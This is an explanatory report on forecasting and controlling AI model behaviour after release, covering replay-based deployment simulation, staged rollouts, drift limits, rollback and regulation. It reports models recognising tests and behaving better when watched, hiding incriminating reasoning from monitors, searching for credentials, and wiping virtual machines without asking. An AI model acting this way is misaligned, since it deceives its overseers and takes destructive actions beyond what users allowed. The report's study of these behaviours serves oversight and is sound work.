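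A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, warned that if GPT-5.6 Sol's successors show far fewer faults, they may have become better at evading detection, and that ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out.

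### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and each can read or change files and online services. A developer cannot restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools, writing the output that each command would have produced. They gave it four aids:

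- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including a failed connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replayed the final turn. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions in random order and was asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

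This shows only that the simulated tools' output looked plausible to one judge, not that it was correct. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions to GPT-5.4, which produced rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones. OpenAI had the complete code for every session, so the method may work less well where an agent depends on email, payments or other people's systems.

OpenAI has since used simulated tools to study its newer models. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take severe actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When it monitored its staff's real sessions, it found an increase of similar size. In one session, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it wiped three others without asking. The forecast was easier than most because some of the replayed sessions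 came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged severe actions in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a 53% drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Astra also showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the replay may not explain the whole gap. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

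Another problem is that the monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found in other tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. If so, the real improvement was smaller than 53%.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted rates of behaviours were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent private conversations. Predictions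 based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect probably depends on the behaviour. A grader can recognise hate from the reply alone, but seeing the reasoning helps it tell whether a model concealed its uncertainty.

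Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with two more models. When given prompts from WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written the prompts more than a year before the model existed. An outside auditor could therefore have found this behaviour without OpenAI's data.

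The method was much less accurate for six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The exact figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across eight kinds of misalignment, which include all six. Still, a large difference would not be surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

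Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because ordinary prompts reveal something about serious misbehaviour or because both rankings mainly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its developer, although another OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking.

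### What replay leaves out

Deployment simulation tests one new reply at a time, so it could miss a model that flatters a user slightly more with every message, because each reply might look acceptable on its own. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but most of their categories were faults that a grader can recognise in one reply.

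Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, simulate whole conversations for the customer-service agents of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent, while simulated tools supply the account data. The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four released versions of an agent. Average failure scores in the simulated and real conversations rose and fell together across the versions. Four versions is a small sample, since a random ranking of them would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the real one.

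Nubank uses the simulation to discard weak candidates, not to estimate exact rates, and then runs an A/B test on the rest. With one model chosen this way, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points. Invented customers let the conversation continue past the single reply that a replayed opening allows, but they may be less realistic because they are too polite or too clear, as in the shopping study.

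The OpenAI study also used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through the API. People who discuss confidential work or private troubles may be more likely to use these options, so the forecasts could be less accurate for them.

The grader is another source of error, and comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release may not reveal it. If the grader detects only half of all bad replies, the forecast and the measured count could both be 10 when the true number is 20. OpenAI checked its graders before the study, but any type of bad reply they consistently miss would be missing from both the forecast and the later check.

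Some faults are too rare to show up in a sample of replayed conversations. OpenAI considers its method unsuitable for behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume, a fault at that limit would occur about 12,500 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimates for the oversampling. Developers could also combine replay with extreme-value forecasts.

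None of these corrections helps with uses that do not exist yet. If a new model can make phone calls, no old conversation will include a user asking it to ring a landlord. The forecasts in the study were for successive versions of one product with broadly similar abilities, so they are weak evidence that replay would work for a release that adds a major new ability. For such a release, a developer may have to learn from a small group of real users before giving everyone access.

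## Checking, limiting and reversing updates after release

A developer usually tests a new model checkpoint, then releases it to a small share of users before everyone else, monitors it, and restricts or withdraws it if something goes wrong. The same sequence works for a new system prompt or a change to the serving software.

### Testing each new checkpoint

A regression test checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. The developer keeps a set of inputs, with the behaviour it expects, and runs every new checkpoint on them. In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems, 10 of whom made test sets like this. Before each release, a team that built a voice assistant tested its model on text with common typing errors. The team also had an internal website where anyone could add an input and the output they expected.

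An average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old and new checkpoints each pass 950 of 1,000 tests. If the new one fixes 30 old failures and adds 30 new ones, 30 things that users may have relied on have stopped working, so the developer has to compare the two checkpoints test by test. One of the interviewees worked for a speech-training company that had to switch from Google's transcription service to Amazon's because an update had stopped Google's from detecting words such as "um". Most customers probably didn't miss those words, but the company's product depended on detecting them.

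A fixed limit on the number of failures becomes harder to meet as a test set grows. A chatbot engineer told Cabrera and colleagues that being allowed fewer than five failures made it "super hard to make progress" once there were many tests. A model that passes each test 99.5% of the time would fail 10 of 2,000 tests on average and meet that limit only about 3% of the time. A developer can instead limit the share of failures, and keep a stricter rule for the few tests where any failure would be serious.

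Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer runs 20 equally good checkpoints on the same 1,000 questions and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. If each checkpoint's true accuracy is 90% and their errors are independent, the highest score would typically be nearly 92%. The developer would need to test the released checkpoint on new questions to find out that it is no better than the others.

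### Releasing to a small share of users

A staged release might start with 1% of users, then move to 10%, 50% and finally everyone. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and an update has a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. A full release would cause about 10,000 cases on the first day, while a 1% release would cause about 100. The smaller release helps only if the developer notices the fault before moving to the next stage.

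If the developer picks the first users at random, the release is also an A/B test, and a standard formula gives the number of conversations it needs. To distinguish an old rate p₁ from a new rate p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent observations. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, which means that it reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

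| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Observations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million |

With 235,000 conversations in each group, the developer would expect about 24 cases from the old version and 47 from the new one. If the new version handled 1% of 100 million daily conversations, it would reach 235,000 in under six hours but take more than three weeks to reach 23.5 million. The actual wait would be about a third shorter, because the other 99% of users supply more than enough data on the old version.

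Real tests usually need more data than the formula suggests, partly because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has 20 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many conversations, or about 680,000 instead of 235,000. An imperfect grader has an even larger effect. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, the developer has to distinguish 11 flags per 10,000 conversations from 12, which takes about 1.8 million conversations in each group.

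Developers also tend to look at the results before the test has finished. A developer who checks five times as the data come in, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. Using a level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%.

A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Even a test with 80% power misses one real problem in five. Tests also measure only what the company records, which is how GPT-4o's flattering update passed its A/B tests. Faults that arise only when many copies of a model interact may not appear until most users have the new version.

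### Many checkpoints and a fixed reference

A developer that releases frequent updates has to repeat these tests, and each test can raise a false alarm. At the 5% level, testing 14 harmless checkpoints has about an even chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows 144 checkpoints in 30 days, which would produce about seven false alarms on average. Dividing the 5% among all 144 tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would then take about 590,000 conversations in each group.

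The opposite problem is that small real losses can go undetected. If each checkpoint makes a fault 2% more common than it was in the last, the rate doubles after 35 checkpoints, or about a week at Cursor's pace. The developer would need nearly 400 million conversations in each group to detect the first increase, from 1 to 1.02 in 10,000, so comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints would probably all miss the change. Comparing the thirty-fifth checkpoint with the original would take only 235,000 conversations in each group.

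Each update should be compared with both the original model and the version it replaces. Suppose a medical program makes 10 errors per 1,000 scans, an update cuts this to 4, and the next update raises it to 9. The latest version is still better than the original, but it makes more than twice as many errors as the version it replaced. For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends both comparisons in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

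The developer has to keep the fixed reference model running for a small group of users or replay recent conversations to it. Its old results came from last year's queries, so without new results, a change in what people ask would look like a change in the model. The developer also has to keep good records. Cabrera and colleagues found that teams often ran their evaluations inconsistently and with different tools, so records of a model's past performance were fragmented or lost.

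### When the model learns between tests

All these comparisons need a checkpoint that stays the same while the developer tests it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that evaluations go out of date if a model keeps learning from its users. A government institute's report on a model is useful because the public gets the same model the institute tested. If every conversation can change the weights, the model keeps changing after the test, and the report no longer describes the one people are using.

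The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Its behaviour changes even though nobody attacks it. It picks up methods of attack from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It learns that people who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and be more cautious in them than elsewhere.

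Several experiments have found that harmless training weakens refusals, which is good evidence for part of this account, but they used separate rounds of training on fairly small models. The essay says that leading models did not yet learn continually, and that doing so at large scale was probably some way off. Cursor's method falls between frozen models and continual learning. Each checkpoint stays fixed long enough to test, but the result may apply to the public version for only a few hours. The essay treats evaluations of a frozen model as valid until the next update, which is too optimistic because new users, tools or instructions can change a product's behaviour without any change to the weights.

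The Oxford initiative suggests four responses and says that none is fully developed. The first is a limit on drift, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from the version that was tested. A developer can already measure such a distance. One common measure compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the possible outputs:

Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over all possible outputs,

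where p is the tested version's probability and q is the current version's. The difficulty is that a single figure for all queries mostly reflects common, harmless changes. Suppose the tested model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the current one uses "Sure" 80% of the time. That adds about 0.22 to the average distance. Now suppose the model's refusal rate for one dangerous kind of request falls from 99% to 90%, so that it complies ten times as often. If those requests are one in 10,000, this adds only 0.000007. A useful drift limit therefore has to name the behaviour it covers. SafeAnchor, for example, set one for the refusal rate. No one can set such a limit for a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

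Update logs, the second proposal, are practical today for a company that trains on its own servers. It can save the data, code and weights for each update and later rebuild any version. But it could not tell from the log which of a million examples caused a change in behaviour, and might have to retrain without the suspected ones to find out. Logs also conflict with privacy. Stored user sessions are a target for theft, as Cursor found in 2026. In federated learning with secure aggregation, the server has no access to individual contributions, so it cannot log them.

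The third proposal is to separate the stable parts of a model, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. A developer can check that the stable weights are exactly the same after an update, but this does not guarantee that the model behaves the same. The experiments with LoRA showed that changing only an adapter can undo safety training. A filter that runs outside the model is easier to keep separate from the parts that learn, but it can stop only what it detects.

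Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with constant monitoring, and regulators would see the results in real time. This is possible now for common behaviours, but a version may be replaced before monitoring can detect a change in rare ones. A service with a million conversations a day and a new version every five hours would collect about 208,000 conversations per version, even if every user had the new version. That is too few to reliably detect a behaviour becoming twice as common, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations.

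The essay also warns that a model tested continuously might learn to pass the tests. Developers can avoid the most direct form of this by testing a saved copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. In the longer term, the essay suggests checking the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal. If researchers knew the 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those after every update instead of testing large numbers of prompts, and might see damage before the model's behaviour changed. The essay acknowledges that the tools to do this do not exist yet. Even if they did, a model could keep all 50 features and still learn a way round them.

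### Monitoring, restriction and shutdown

When monitoring reveals a problem, a company can withdraw the model, but it also has other options. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of response for companies that run a model on their own servers.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or keep access only for approved customers |
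| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, users or applications |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from fine-tuning it |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing or other tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, power off its servers, or delete it |

A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. This makes long-running agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months tracking down those responsible. The model's weights had not changed, so retesting the same checkpoint under the old limit would probably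 have found nothing.

Some responses have to be automatic because people are too slow. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But automatic systems also act on false alarms. A monitor that runs every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will do so about once a week. If each false alarm shut down the product, customers would leave, and if each one woke an engineer, the engineer might begin to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for severe responses, such as shutdown.

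The company must also decide in advance who may act. In another invented case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. The response plan gives the security team the authority to shut the model down, so the team does so without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as customers build products on it. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science chatbot, after three days, before many products could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies use, especially if a less careful competitor is ready to take the customers. They recommend that developers and these customers agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator.

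### What a rollback cannot undo

To be able to roll back a product, the developer needs to save the whole combination of weights, system prompt and tools that it tested, because the old weights may behave differently with a newer prompt or set of tools. Even then, switching everyone back can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o.

A rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Files deleted by an agent stay deleted, and notes it saved to a user's memory will still influence the restored model. If bad training data caused the fault and the developer doesn't remove that data, the next update may bring the fault back. The earlier version may also have the same fault. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time case, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could hijack requests too.

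These measures don't work on copies of a model that the developer does not control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the company can release a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models that the developer or another upstream company still controls, and describe these restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models.

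Software installed on customers' equipment is a milder case of the same problem. In May 2021, Caption Health found that a program for analysing heart ultrasound scans could include the wrong video frames and so produce incorrect estimates. Only 15 systems had the faulty version. The company telephoned the customers, emailed them the next day, and asked them to check the program's results carefully until it could update their systems. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) lists the recall as closed in January 2023, 20 months later. Some of that time may have been paperwork, but the program was in use with a known fault for at least part of it. A company can't telephone the owners of a million phones, and a phone that is switched off will keep the faulty version until it reconnects.

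A developer could make installed copies stop working unless they regularly contacted a server. That would limit how long a bad version could stay in use, but a heart scanner that stopped working whenever the hospital's internet connection failed would also be dangerous.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The FDA normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let the agency approve some changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The current version of the FDA's guidance (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

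- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The 2024 version gives the example of a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the manufacturer discovers that a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, it cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan did not include the claim or a method for testing it. If an update fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the update.

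The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes an authorised plan for a later version of Caption Health's heart software, which estimates the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The plan allows four kinds of change: training on more data, using additional ultrasound views, improving how the software runs the algorithm, and making it faster. Each new version must stay within fixed limits, including a typical error below 9.2 percentage points compared with experts. The plan also requires some new data in each test set and limits how many times the company may reuse a set, which reduces the role of luck in choosing a version.

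In a study of 186 patients, the authorised version had a typical error of 7.2 points. The 9.2-point limit alone would let the company release an update that was a point less accurate. The published list of criteria is incomplete, so the plan may include others that would prevent this, but the example shows why a fixed limit can't replace comparing versions.

Caption Health's software does not learn while doctors use it. The company locks each version before release, offers only one version in the United States, and keeps contacting customers until they have installed it. In June 2026, the FDA added this type of device to federal rules through an order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices* (2026). Manufacturers must now give users a version history and explain how they will notify users of changes.

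Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study that found them in 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The true number may be slightly higher, because the study dates the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, but the FDA had authorised Caption Health's in February. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates can change. MedTech Dive reported that an FDA official told a meeting the agency had not authorised any adaptive devices as of November 2024.

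### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

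The definition is somewhat circular, because a provider often cannot tell whether an unplanned update affects compliance until it has tested the update. The provider would therefore have to do some testing for each such update. It would also have to compare each version with the one it originally assessed, because small changes can add up.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring program learns from how well new employees perform. It gets no data on the people it rejected, so if it wrongly rejects graduates of one college, it may never receive the evidence that would correct it. Interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants, whatever their score, would provide some of that evidence.

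These rules do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

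California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to get approval for a release.

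SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but sets no numerical threshold. A developer that judged each update only against the previous one might never reach its own threshold, even if the model changed greatly over a year.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
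| FDA change control plans | In use | A significant change outside the authorised plan, or one that does not follow its methods |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| California's SB 53 | In effect | A new frontier model, or a version that meets the developer's own criteria for substantial modification |

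All three triggers depend on a change to the product. SB 53's trigger is a change to the model itself, so new instructions like those that led Grok to praise Hitler would probably not count. A change in the users alone, such as ChatGPT users' growing demand for personal advice, would not meet any of the three. The FDA partly addresses this gap by expecting manufacturers to monitor how safely and effectively their devices work in use, which could reveal a problem caused by a change in the patients rather than the software.
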